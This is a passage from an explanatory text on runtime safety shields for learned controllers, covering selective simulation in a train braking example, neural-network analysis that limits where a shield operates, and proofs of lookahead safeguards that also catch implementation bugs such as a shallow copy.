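Another design simulates only where a rule gives no answer. Suppose the train is again travelling at 20 m/s, and slopes can weaken its brakes by up to half but never strengthen them. With 400 metres or more ahead of it, the train can stop on any permitted track, so the state is safe. With less than 200 metres, it can't stop in time even on level ground. Between these distances, the answer depends on the track's slopes, so the safeguard simulates braking using a stored map of them. The rule settles all other cases with one calculation, so the safeguard runs simulations only where they can change the decision.

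Pranger and Könighofer mention a related method by Corsi and colleagues, which first analyses the neural network. The shield then operates only in regions where this analysis found the network could act unsafely.

Engineers can also prove that the lookahead code is correct. Bastani does this for his algorithm by induction, with recoverability as the invariant, and his proof has the same structure as those of Feng and colleagues.

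A proof about the algorithm doesn't cover mistakes in the program, such as a shallow copy that lets the simulation change the real record of other vehicles. A machine-checked proof of the program would expose this mistake, because it would have to show that a check leaves the real state unchanged. Such proofs are practical for short reactive programs, as the solver's results for the 174 steel-rolling programs show. A lookahead loop is harder to verify because the solver has to follow every branch of the controller and the model through each simulated step. Bastani's design makes this easier because his guarantee doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. The proof can treat the controller's proposal as an arbitrary action and cover only the check, the model and the backup.
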